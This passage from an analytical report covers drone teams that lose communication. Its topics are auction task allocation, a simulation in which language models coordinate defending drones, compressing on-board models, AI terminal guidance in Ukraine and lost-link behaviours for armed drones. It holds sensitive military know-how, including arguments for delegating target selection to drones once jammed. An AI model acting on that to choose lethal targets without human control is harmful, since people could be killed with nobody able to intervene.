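4. Give way: if a teammate has made a higher bid for its task, it drops the task and goes back to step 2.

A fixed rule settles ties, such as favouring the machine with the lower number.

Suppose three drones have to watch a bridge, a ford and a wood, and score them as follows.

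| | Bridge | Ford | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Drone B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone C | 4 | 8 | 5 |

A and B both bid on the bridge, and C bids 8 on the ford. After the first exchange, B receives A's bid of 9 and gives up the bridge. B's score of 7 for the ford doesn't beat C's 8, so B takes the wood. The next exchange changes nothing, so the auction ends.

The total score is 9 + 3 + 8 = 20. A commander with the whole table could get 21 by sending B to the ford and C to the wood. The auction misses this because nothing in its rules makes C give up the ford. If scores are fixed and never negative, the auction still gets at least half the best possible total. Each winning bid can block at most two pairings from the best plan, and neither can have a higher score than that bid.

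### One broken link

If the link between A and B fails, C passes A's bid on to B, as a relay in a mesh network would. B yields to A one exchange later than before, but the result is the same.

If B also loses its link to C, it does not receive the bid of 9. A and B both fly to the bridge, no aircraft watches the wood, and the team's useful score falls to 17. When B comes back into range, the first list it receives shows A's higher bid, so it gives up the bridge and takes the wood. At 20 metres per second, a two-minute break could send B 2.4 kilometres in the wrong direction.

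Machine B can't easily detect that it has lost contact with its team. Software may treat a list that has stopped changing as a sign of agreement, but B's list has stopped changing because no messages are reaching it. B could check when it last received a message from each teammate, but it would still have to choose a task without information about the others' choices.

### Planning several tasks ahead

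CBAA gives each machine one task at a time. In an extension called the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each machine bids on a sequence of tasks. This can save travel, but the plans are more fragile. The score for a third task depends on where the second one leaves the machine, so a machine that loses its second task also has to release every task after it.

Lott and Honary simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid. In one test, the robots had to settle on a complete plan before moving. Three of the five methods, including a version of the bundle auction, became less reliable as messages were lost, while the other two stayed stable in every condition.

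DMCHBA, one of those two, needs no bidding. Each robot uses the same fixed procedure to work out the whole team's assignment, so robots with the same information get the same answer. But the test gave every robot all the positions and targets in advance, so this method sent no messages that could be lost.

The results with moving robots are better evidence, because those robots could also lose messages about each other's positions. Across 24 kinds of degraded communication, the longest route any DMCHBA robot travelled averaged 24.78 steps, close to the best method's 24.49. With any of the methods, lost messages could still cause duplicate work, because a robot that never hears that a teammate has reached a target may go there too.

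### A test with language models

Some drones in Ukraine reportedly work in small groups that decide among themselves which drone attacks and when, according to *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). The researchers tested language models in a similar role, in a simulation where four drones defend an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. Every drone on both sides used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model.

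In the commander team, one defender's model assigned every task. In the consensus team, each defender calculated its bids with a formula, its model adjusted them, and the CBAA auction resolved the conflicts. The independent team used the same bids without the auction. Each team played from 30 starting configurations under five network conditions, and the experiment totaled 900 episodes.

The table shows how often intruders got through in the four conditions without false reports. It then gives the percentage-point change from a perfect network under three kinds of trouble, with 95% confidence intervals.

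| Team | Intruders got through | Losses in bursts | Limited radio range | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 32% | +10 (−6 to +26) | +18 (+1 to +36) | +12 (−4 to +27) |
| Consensus | 15% | 0 (−15 to +15) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +5 (−6 to +16) |
| Independent | 29% | +8 (−6 to +23) | +12 (−3 to +26) | +3 (−14 to +21) |

The consensus team did 17 points better overall than the commander team, with an interval of 9 to 24, so its advantage is fairly reliable. Most of the difference came from episodes with four intruders. The gap between the commander and independent teams could easily be due to chance.

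The evidence about bad networks is weaker. Only the commander team's rise under limited radio range has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. A plausible reason for that rise is that only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The consensus team's network was in one piece just 14% of the time, yet its results were no worse. Duplicate choices did return, as they did for drone B, and appeared in 27% of checks, compared with none on the perfect network.

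Losing 30% of messages at random changed no team's result by more than 2 points. The defenders repeated their reports ten times a second, so the chance of losing ten in a row was 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. When losses came in bursts, the periods of heavy loss averaged only a third of a second, so the study provides little evidence about jamming that lasts for minutes.

### Was the commander or the model at fault?

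Roughly ten points of the 17-point gap between the commander and consensus teams appeared even on the perfect network, so lost messages did not cause them. On that network, intruders got past the commander team in 15 of 60 episodes, or 25%, while the consensus team's rate works out at about 15%.

Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks the commander's model assigned were scouting for intruders. Intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the consensus team. The consensus team's bid formula gave scouting a value, so its defenders scouted about half the time before first contact. The study therefore partly compares a sensible formula with a weak model's judgement.

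On the perfect network, with a stronger model (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol) as commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes, about as often as against the consensus team with the weak model. Ullah and colleagues did not test this commander with limited radio range, where a central design should have the most trouble.

They also varied how much authority the models in the consensus team had. At low authority, a model could choose one of four sets of weights for the bid formula, rate intruders as low, medium or high priority, and name up to three preferred tasks. It could not remove a known intruder from the list. At high authority, it set all 12 weights itself and could reduce the value of chasing an intruder to zero.

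The weak model let intruders through in 53% of episodes at high authority, compared with 15% at low authority. Once it knew about one intruder, it typically focused on it so much that it neglected watching and scouting for others. On the perfect network with four intruders, the weak model failed in 23 of 30 episodes at high authority and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7. But the weak model at low authority failed no more often than GPT-6.1 Sol at high authority, so the extra authority brought no benefit even with the better model. The researchers added the comparison of authority levels after seeing some results, which usually calls for caution, but a 38-point difference is unlikely to be chance.

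Some of the study's simplifications probably helped the decentralised teams. Every defender knew exactly where its teammates were, even when the network was down, so a drone that had lost contact could still avoid watching the same ground as the others. Sensors made no errors, and the drones moved as points on a flat surface. The simulation also paused while the models answered. The weak model typically took 2 seconds to answer and the stronger one took 5.7 seconds. In 5.7 seconds, a real intruder flying at 20 metres per second would cover 114 metres.

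Earlier work that Ullah and colleagues cite is more favourable to central control. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of coordinating language models in a robot team. The decentralised version had a lower success rate than the central planner, and hybrid designs did best. Kim and colleagues evaluated 260 configurations of AI agents and found that independent agents amplified errors more than centrally coordinated ones did.

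These findings can be reconciled. Chen's decentralised robots tried to agree through rounds of debate, whereas the consensus team resolved conflicts with a fixed rule. Chen's robots also faced no opponents, and each had full information about the environment. The safest reading is that language models should not have to negotiate task assignments when a simple auction can settle them.

### Working through silence

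Learned policies can also cope with missing messages. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) describes machines trained to cross each other's paths without colliding. Each machine sees only its nearest neighbour and learns what to tell the others. At every step it plans a short series of moves, makes the first one, and revises the rest. If no messages arrive, it continues from its last plan, which it can adjust using what it sees.

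In simulation with four machines, 97% reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% for a version that had no messages. In one illustrated run, all four reached their goals with messages switched off 75% of the time, but at 95% only one did. The policy had no training with missing messages, so this tolerance came from reusing old plans, but a plan of a few moves can only cover short gaps. The policy also ran on four small wheeled robots, which swapped places, but the dropout tests were all simulated.

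Machines can also predict messages that don't arrive from teammates. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, built Herald, a module added to each machine's existing software. It learns how teammates' states usually change, estimates each missing message from past messages and any that did arrive, and attaches a confidence to the estimate.

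Herald was tested in battles in the video game StarCraft II with 90% packet loss, so a run of missing messages lasted ten steps on average. Across five scenarios, teams with Herald kept an average of 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication, compared with 76.7% for the best competing method. The table shows three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Perfect communication | Herald | Reuse the last message | No communication |
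|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight against eight | 81.8% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 51.6% |
| Five against six | 39.3% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Six holding a corridor | 57.9% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 6.1% |

Herald's loss was larger than average in the five-against-six battle, where it kept only 77% of the ideal win rate. Reusing old messages in that battle was slightly worse than having none, much as stale memory was in AgentComm-Bench.

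Herald's teammates are easier to predict than many real ones would be, because they all run the same trained policy. A drone with a human pilot or another company's software could behave very differently. Prediction also misses unexpected events, so if a silent teammate has just spotted a new air-defence battery, the others can't infer that from its earlier messages.

When machines can't communicate at all, duplicate work may be useful. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, simulated drones that survey an area and can deliver their data only by returning to base. If three drones divide the area, all three have to return:

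0.73 × 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 68%

If each drone surveys the whole area by a different route, each has only about a 71% chance of returning, but one is enough:

1 − 0.29³ ≈ 98%

The 98% figure is based on the assumption that losing one drone does not affect the others' chances. On this map, one viewpoint was far more dangerous than the rest, and all three drones had to visit it. If an air-defence unit there has just shot down the first drone, the others' chances may be much worse than calculated. Each drone also has to fly further, and the model does not check whether its battery will last.

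### When a team splits and rejoins

Suppose four drones are searching eight areas when jamming splits them into two pairs. Neither pair can tell whether the other is out of contact or destroyed. If each pair assumes the other is still working, half the areas may never be searched. If each assumes the other is destroyed and searches all eight areas, some will be searched twice. Repeating a search wastes time, and repeating a strike with a one-way attack drone also uses up a drone. This problem didn't arise in Ullah and colleagues' simulation because the defenders always had accurate information about which teammates were still active.

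When the pairs meet again, they can easily combine their records of finished work. If one pair has searched areas 1 to 3 and the other areas 3 to 5, the merged list has five finished areas and three left. It should keep the time of each search, because something may have moved into an area since then.

Unfinished tasks are harder, because both pairs may have claimed area 6. Giving the area to the highest bidder can go wrong when bids are out of date. Drone A might have bid 9 when it was close by, then flown several kilometres away. Its bid would still beat a new bid of 7 from a drone already at the edge of the area.

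The perimeter-defence auction avoids this by restarting every second with new scores, which requires more messages. Small changes in the scores could also make drones keep switching tasks, so the bid formula subtracts a penalty for abandoning a pursuit.

*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes another way to merge plans. Each machine checks for teammates whose plans conflict, for example because both claim the same task or order a group of tasks differently. It compares the total cost of the conflicting plans, then adopts one teammate's allocation for all the affected tasks. This avoids combining parts of plans that don't work together, but it may discard good parts of the rejected plan.

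When one machine commands a team, a group that loses contact with it may appoint a new commander. If the groups then reconnect, the team needs a rule for which commander to obey, such as the one with the lower ID number, and the other commander's orders have to expire.

### What one captured or lying member can do

In the false-report condition, one captured defender sent its teammates false reports that placed an intruder 10 units from its true position, in an arena 100 units wide. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes. Defenders kept the report with the latest observation time, and nothing checked whether it was true.

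Across all three teams, false reports raised the rate at which intruders got through by 7 percentage points, with an interval of −2 to 15. Each team's own interval also includes zero, so the harm is uncertain. The damage may have been limited because a defender that could see the intruder would soon replace the false position with its own observation. The captured defender was also never the commander, and a captured commander could misdirect the whole team without falsifying any reports.

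False bids might do more harm than a false position. If drone C claimed bids of 100 for the bridge, the ford and the wood, A and B would leave all three to C. Ullah and colleagues did not test false bids. Other drones that know roughly where C is could calculate what it ought to bid and reject anything far higher. They could also reopen a task if the winner makes no progress towards it. Digital signatures would stop C from forging A's bids, but not from sending false bids of its own.

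Comparing reports helps when several drones can see the same thing. If three drones report an intruder's position and the team takes the middle value of each coordinate, one false report can't move the estimate outside the range of the other two. With only two reports, the team can detect a disagreement but can't tell which report is false.

Herald includes a learned check of this kind. It compares each message with a prediction of what that teammate would send and with messages from the others, and treats suspicious ones as lost. Hu and colleagues report that this restored performance in the corridor battle, even when an attacker had hijacked several of the six teammates. But they trained a separate checker for each type of attack, and a real team wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

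A machine can also disrupt its team without sending false information. When two machines in Koirala and Campbell's simulation ignored the others and headed straight for their goals, the success rate with four machines fell from 97% to 80%. A damaged drone that can no longer receive messages might behave similarly.

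## Running AI models on board when the cloud is out of reach

The drones in Ullah and colleagues' simulation got their decisions from commercial language models that run in data centres. A real drone that has lost its link can use only the model it carries. Memory, power, heat and speed limit how large that model can be.

### What fits on a small machine

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The memory they take up is the number of weights times the bits that store each one. For a model with 8 billion weights:

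at 16 bits each: 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits = 16 gigabytes

at 4 bits each: 8 billion × 4 = 32 billion bits = 4 gigabytes

A language model also needs working memory for the text it processes. A typical model of this size uses about 130 kilobytes for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a briefing of 8,000 tokens adds about a gigabyte. A computer with exactly 4 gigabytes of memory therefore couldn't run the 4-gigabyte model.

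A larger version also runs more slowly, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for every token. If the memory supplies 100 gigabytes per second, the 16-gigabyte version can write at most about 6 tokens per second and the 4-gigabyte version at most 25. A 200-token answer would therefore take at least 32 seconds with the 16-gigabyte version and 8 seconds with the 4-gigabyte version.

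Models that find vehicles in images can be far smaller. One with 10 million weights at 8 bits each takes up 10 megabytes, so fitting it in memory is easier than processing images as fast as the camera captures them. At 30 frames per second, the computer has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If it processes only five frames per second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres between processed frames.

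The computer also drains the battery. If a quadcopter needs 200 watts to hover and can stay up for half an hour, a 20-watt computer raises its power consumption by 10% and shortens the flight by nearly three minutes. Nearly all of the computer's power becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows itself down, so a model that runs fast enough on a test bench may be too slow in a sealed case in summer.

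Cost matters most for drones that fly only once. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a guidance module for small attack drones that costs $50 to $100, including the camera. The Vector, a reusable surveillance drone described in the same study, carries a much more capable Nvidia computer.

### Making a model smaller

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.13 apart, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Each error is small, and many cancel out. But a single weight of 8 would stretch the range to between −8 and 8, and every weight between −1 and 1 would become either −0.53 or 0.53. Software avoids this by giving each small group of weights its own range.

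The accuracy lost to quantisation depends heavily on the size of the model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss in language models using perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In a model with 175 billion weights, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 raised perplexity by less than 1%. In one with 6.7 billion, perplexity rose by about 5% at 4 bits and 37% at 3 bits. Newer methods have probably narrowed these losses, but drones can carry only small models, which lose the most accuracy.

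In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a large model's full set of probabilities, such as 70% truck, 25% bus and 5% tank, which contain more information than the single label "truck". DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues presented in 2019, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the language model it copied, and kept 97% of that model's performance on language tests. A distilled model also tends to copy the large model's mistakes.

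Pruning removes the weights that contribute least. It saves less memory than it seems to, because the computer must record which weights are left. Removing half the weights of the 16-gigabyte model leaves 8 gigabytes of weights plus 1 gigabyte to record their positions. Pruning speeds up the model only if the chip can skip the removed weights.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning an image classifier could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while making it much worse on certain classes and unusual images. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 images in a test set show rocket launchers, and compression cuts the model's accuracy on those 50 from 90% to 50%. The 20 extra mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A force that cares mainly about rocket launchers therefore has to test the compressed model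 on them separately.

Ukrainian developers often start with small models instead. According to CSIS, a team at the defence ministry found that several specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model, though the study gives no scores. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that developers often tailor the training data to one sector of the front and one type of drone, and that even the type of camera matters. A model may therefore work less well when its unit moves to another sector.

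### Switching between a large model and a small one

A machine can use a large remote model while it has a link and a small local model when it doesn't. It first has to detect that the link is gone. Suppose it sends a test message every second and switches to the local model after three replies in a row fail to arrive. On a link that loses 20% of these exchanges at random, it would switch needlessly about every two and a half minutes. Waiting for five missing replies cuts this to about once an hour, but delays the response to a real outage by another two seconds.

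Short test messages can get through a link that is too weak for the actual work. A better design gives every request a deadline and runs the local and remote models at once. The machine uses the remote answer if it arrives by the deadline and otherwise uses the local one. Running both models uses more battery power, much as keeping a second radio connection live does, but it leaves hardly any gap when the machine switches between them. The local model also needs its own copy of recent reports and instructions, or it will start with no record of what the remote model was doing.

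Switching back to the remote model too early can also cause trouble, because an unstable link could make the machine alternate between two models that give conflicting results for the same vehicle. Requiring the link to hold for, say, 30 seconds before switching back prevents most of this.

Some systems run the small model all the time and send cases to the large one only when the small model's confidence is low. This saves a great deal of capacity, but losing the link does harm out of proportion to the number of messages blocked, because those are the cases the small model handles worst.

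When the link returns, the large model can check the small model's results. For this check, the machine has to save each result with its time, the image behind it and the version of the model that produced it. 500 detections with a 5-kilobyte image each total 2.5 megabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second but more than half an hour at 10,000 bits per second. On the slower link, the machine should first send the detections that somebody is about to act on.

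Both models' answers come from the same picture, so software should not count them as two sightings. If each model gives an 80% chance that a vehicle is hostile, software that starts from even odds and treats the answers as independent evidence will put the combined chance at 94%. If the large model rejects a detection, the correction must reach everyone who received the original report. Replacing the old entry would hide that someone may already have acted on it.

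### What the user needs to be told

Suppose a headquarters is used to a remote model whose detections are right 95% of the time, and it has to switch to a local model whose detections are right 80% of the time. Out of 200 detections, 40 would then be false instead of 10. If the screen still draws the same box around each detection, the staff have no reason to be more careful.

The display should therefore show which model is in use and when the switch happened. It should also show that model's own error rates, measured in similar conditions, because a 90% confidence score from one model may be much less reliable than the same score from another. The rate of missed targets should be shown separately, because a model that finds 60% of vehicles instead of 90% puts fewer on the map, and staff could conclude that fewer are present.

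A system should stop offering some tasks when it has only a small onboard language model to run them. A small model will usually produce a fluent summary of a hundred conflicting reports even if the summary is inaccurate, so a user can't tell from the text alone that the task was too hard for it.

### Updates over a thin link

A model does not change after its training ends, so it can become outdated when the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, which can happen every week. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new combat data for this reason.

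An adapter is a small set of new weights that adjusts a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Sending an adapter instead of the whole 4-gigabyte model avoids a nine-hour transfer at 1 megabit per second. A 20-megabyte adapter holds 10 million weights at 16 bits each, about one for every 800 in the original model.

20 megabytes = 160 million bits; 160 million ÷ 1 million per second = 160 seconds

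Even at 10,000 bits per second, the adapter would arrive in four and a half hours. But an adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained for, so a force using five versions of a model needs five adapters. Engineers also have to test each adapter on the compressed model, because one that works with a 16-bit model may do less well with the 4-bit version.

Getting training examples out of the combat area can take longer than sending the update in. A thousand images of 100 kilobytes each are five times the size of the adapter. Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, according to CSIS. Its engineers then update all the stations remotely. A station that had lost its link would still pick up the new weapon's sound but might not recognise it.

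Drones stored in a depot are easier to update because somebody can load the new model by cable before launch. A low-bandwidth link is a bigger obstacle for machines that stay in the field for weeks.

The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. The footage should contain many rare sights, but it can't show camouflage that the enemy adopts after it was filmed.

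A machine also has to check that an update is genuine. The sender uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and the machine checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail, and an enemy who captures the machine finds only the public key, which can't produce new signatures. The enemy could still resend an old, properly signed update, so the machine should reject any version older than the one it has, unless a newly signed order authorizes the older version.

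A signature proves who sent the file but doesn't show whether the model is any good. Attackers disabled Viasat's modems with genuine management commands. A safer design would have the machine keep its previous model, run the new one on stored test images, and reject the update if the score drops.

Ukrainian firms also encrypt the AI models on their drones to make them hard to copy if a drone is captured, according to CSIS. Encryption alone wouldn't stop an enemy from switching on a captured drone and testing camouflage in front of its camera. One widely used Ukrainian system, VGI-9, requires a PIN before each mission, which would make such testing harder.

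### Noticing drift without a link

Engineers use the term "drift" for the growing mismatch between a model and the world. A machine that is cut off can't compare its model's answers with correct ones, so it has to rely on indirect signs of drift. The model's confidence scores may fall, or its answers may switch back and forth from one frame to the next. Results from the machine's heat camera and ordinary camera may also start to conflict.

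Suppose the model had low confidence on 8% of vehicles in testing, but has low confidence on 20 out of 100 during one day in the field. Chance alone would typically give 8, plus or minus 3, so something has changed. The software should count each vehicle only once in this comparison, because repeated frames of the same truck are not separate pieces of evidence. Even then, the cause could be fog or snow rather than new camouflage.

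A good decoy produces none of these signs, because the model misidentifies it with high confidence. When the model misses a well-hidden vehicle, it records no detection. People have to find these errors by checking a sample of the images, including those in which the model found nothing, and by comparing reports with what troops later discover on the ground. The sample is likely to be skewed, because footage comes back mainly from flights with a good link, and the model may do worst on the other flights.

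When signs point to drift, a machine without a link has few options. It can report lower confidence, prompt a nearby operator to check more often, or stop using the model for the affected task.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance provides the main field evidence that a small on-board model can make up for a lost link. The pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone using its camera feed, finds a target and selects it on the screen. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. Whether software may select the target itself is a separate question.

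The method works well against jammers that protect a single vehicle or position. CSIS puts their range at roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can fly through the jammed area by itself. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without this help. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports his account, but also reports that industry figures caution the software often still needs improvement.

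Claims about lock-on range vary widely. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics extended the range of its module from 400 metres to 2,000 by summer 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Another Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. The cameras may explain much of this difference. With a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a 6-metre truck at 500 metres is about four pixels across, which gives any model very little to work with. A sharper camera or a narrower view would capture the truck in more pixels.

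### Where the hit rates come from

The most quoted figure comes from the CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She bases this on interviews with several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on these numbers. The study doesn't say how many flights they cover or define success, except to note that crews expect to hit a tank somewhere rather than at its weakest point.

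The study's arithmetic is also imprecise. It describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to eightfold increase. It adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. Success rates of 75% and 12% would produce about the same ratio, so this claim may just restate the same estimate.

The size of the improvement depends just as much on the starting success rate. Operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. In a July 2024 Reuters report carried by the Kyiv Post, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, gave 30–50% for most FPV units and as little as 10% for new pilots. Makarchuk said rates were constantly falling, so the two sets of figures may describe different months. They may also count different things,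 such as all launches versus only completed flights. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times a starting rate of 30–50%.

Makarchuk also predicted that AI-guided drones could reach a hit rate of about 80%. By March 2025, developers claimed to have achieved that rate, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. The prediction may have come true, or people in a small industry may have been repeating a familiar number to one another and to researchers. The commander of a National Guard drone unit, who had tried the technology a couple of times, called the results "quite inconclusive". He said the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and that a skilled pilot with good equipment could do as well.

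Makers' own figures are weaker still:

- The American-backed Bumblebee drone has a direct-hit rate of over 70%, according to a sales pamphlet that DroneXL cites. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, so the company could presumably have published a proper count.
- The Fourth Law says its software makes missions two to five times as successful for 10–20% more money, according to United24 Media. A range that wide probably covers very different pilots and conditions.
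- Shield AI's president puts the hit rate of munitions using its software at 75% or higher in real conflicts, in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*.

Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* traces a success rate "above 80%" for the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone, to a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel has no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders into acting. It would also struggle to count drones that missed and crashed in empty fields.

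A simple calculation shows why the definition of success matters:

overall hit rate = share of drones that get close enough to lock on × share of those that hit

Suppose only 40% of drones get close enough to the target, and 75% of those hit. A maker could truthfully advertise a 75% hit rate, while a unit counting every launch would record 30%, no better than an ordinary unit in 2024. According to the Forbes report, jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. An overall rate of 70–80% is possible only if most of those losses happen in the last few hundred metres, where terminal guidance could prevent them.

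Terminal guidance seems to help when jamming is concentrated around the target, and it seems to help inexperienced pilots most. The size of the gain is uncertain, but a trial of 100 launches with the software and 100 without would easily distinguish a 75% success rate from a 15% one.

### From scepticism to wide use

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use the software. Another manufacturer said Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. Russia's Lancet also had problems. In footage from January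 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones while they waited for the technology to improve.

Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance, although Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real total might be much higher. She thought the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The same article suggests this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fleet of unchanged size became four times as likely to hit, the fleet would score only 2.5 times as many hits.

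Reports from 2026 describe much wider use. According to DroneXL, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of its modules, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on mid-range drones, which attack supply convoys. In September, a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives no hit rate, and the total comes from a single source. If it is right, Ukraine used about 110 Hornets a day, and an army short of money would be unlikely to sustain that rate if the weapon seldom worked.

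These reports don't show that the Institute for the Study of War was wrong in 2025, because its strict definition of fully AI-enabled drones excluded those that can only follow a target chosen by a person. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. The Hornet is that kind of drone, and the sceptical National Guard commander thought the software would suit targets like trucks on open roads. The strongest reports of success in 2026 therefore come from conditions where even critics expected the software to work. They are much weaker evidence about quadcopters hunting soldiers in woodland, where Forbes reported that the software had trouble tracking.

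Most drones may still lack AI guidance. The 80,000 systems from NORDA and X-Drone equal about 4% of Ukraine's drone orders for 2024 alone, though other companies also make such systems. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP in 2026 that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away.

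## What a machine may do when its operator cannot be reached

A drone that carries its own models may be able to finish its mission after its link fails, but someone has to decide before launch whether it should. That decision determines the drone's lost-link behaviour, which starts after a set time without contact from the operator. A bad choice for an unarmed drone usually means losing only the drone and its images, but for an armed drone it can mean killing the wrong people.

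### Five lost-link behaviours

| Behaviour | Unarmed surveillance drone | Armed drone | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Circles and waits for the link | Circles with its weapon locked | The battery runs out, or the enemy shoots down an easy target |
| Return | Brings its stored images home | Brings its weapon home | The enemy jams navigation too, or follows the drone to its base |
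| Land or shut down | Lands at the nearest suitable place | Lands with its weapon disarmed | The enemy captures it, or it comes down on people |
| Continue the last task | Finishes its survey and stores the images | Attacks the target its operator chose | The target has moved, or the orders have changed |
| Act on delegated authority | Chooses new areas to search | Chooses and attacks targets within set limits | It searches the wrong place, or attacks the wrong target and nobody can stop it |

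Returning home is risky when the link is jammed, because the enemy will probably jam satellite navigation as well. Suppose a drone is 20 kilometres from home and flies at 20 metres per second. The trip takes about 17 minutes, but after ten minutes the cheap gyroscopes in the earlier example would put the position estimate off by about 17 kilometres. Without a camera or some other way to correct that estimate, the drone could come down far from home.

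Flying back to the last place where the link worked is easier. If that place is 3 kilometres behind the drone, the trip takes two and a half minutes. A drone with only a compass and an airspeed sensor can't measure a crosswind, so a crosswind of 5 metres per second would push it about 750 metres off course, which is probably close enough to regain contact.

Designers can combine behaviours in stages. A surveillance drone might continue its task for 30 seconds, fly back towards the last good link for five minutes, and then head home. An armed drone could follow the same steps with its weapon locked.

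Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that an enemy can exploit any behaviour it can predict. An enemy who knows that drones circle when they lose contact can jam them and then shoot at them as they circle. Varying where drones wait or which route they take home makes this harder, but it also makes returning drones harder for friendly air defences to recognise.

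### The enemy's off switch

If a commander insists on a live link for every attack, the enemy can stop a weapon as effectively by breaking its link as by shooting it down, and one jammer can stop many weapons at once. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls the link the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a similar reason for interest in autonomous weapons, which could operate where traditional systems lose communications.

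Suppose two armies each have 100 attack drones, and jamming cuts off 80 on each side from their operators. An army that requires human approval at the moment of attack can use only 20, while one that has delegated the decision to the drones can use all 100. Even a government that would rather keep people in charge has a reason to delegate if it expects its enemy to do so.

It is unclear how autonomous Russia's systems in Ukraine are. CSIS warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems there, but the same paper says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end onboard autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest. The paper gives no figures for how often the V2U chooses its own targets.

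The off-switch argument supports some kinds of delegation much better than others. Annett and Giordano point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that autonomy in particular functions doesn't make a whole system autonomous. A drone can navigate on its own without being allowed to choose a target, and terminal guidance can finish an attack that an operator has already approved. If jamming covers only the last 300 metres, a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses them in 15 seconds, so the operator's decision is still recent.

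If the enemy jams the whole of a 30-kilometre flight, the decision is 25 minutes old when the drone arrives. In the earlier example of a command post that may move at any time, the 95% confidence would have fallen to about 26%. The drone would then have to strike a place the target has probably left, find another target by itself, or abort the attack.

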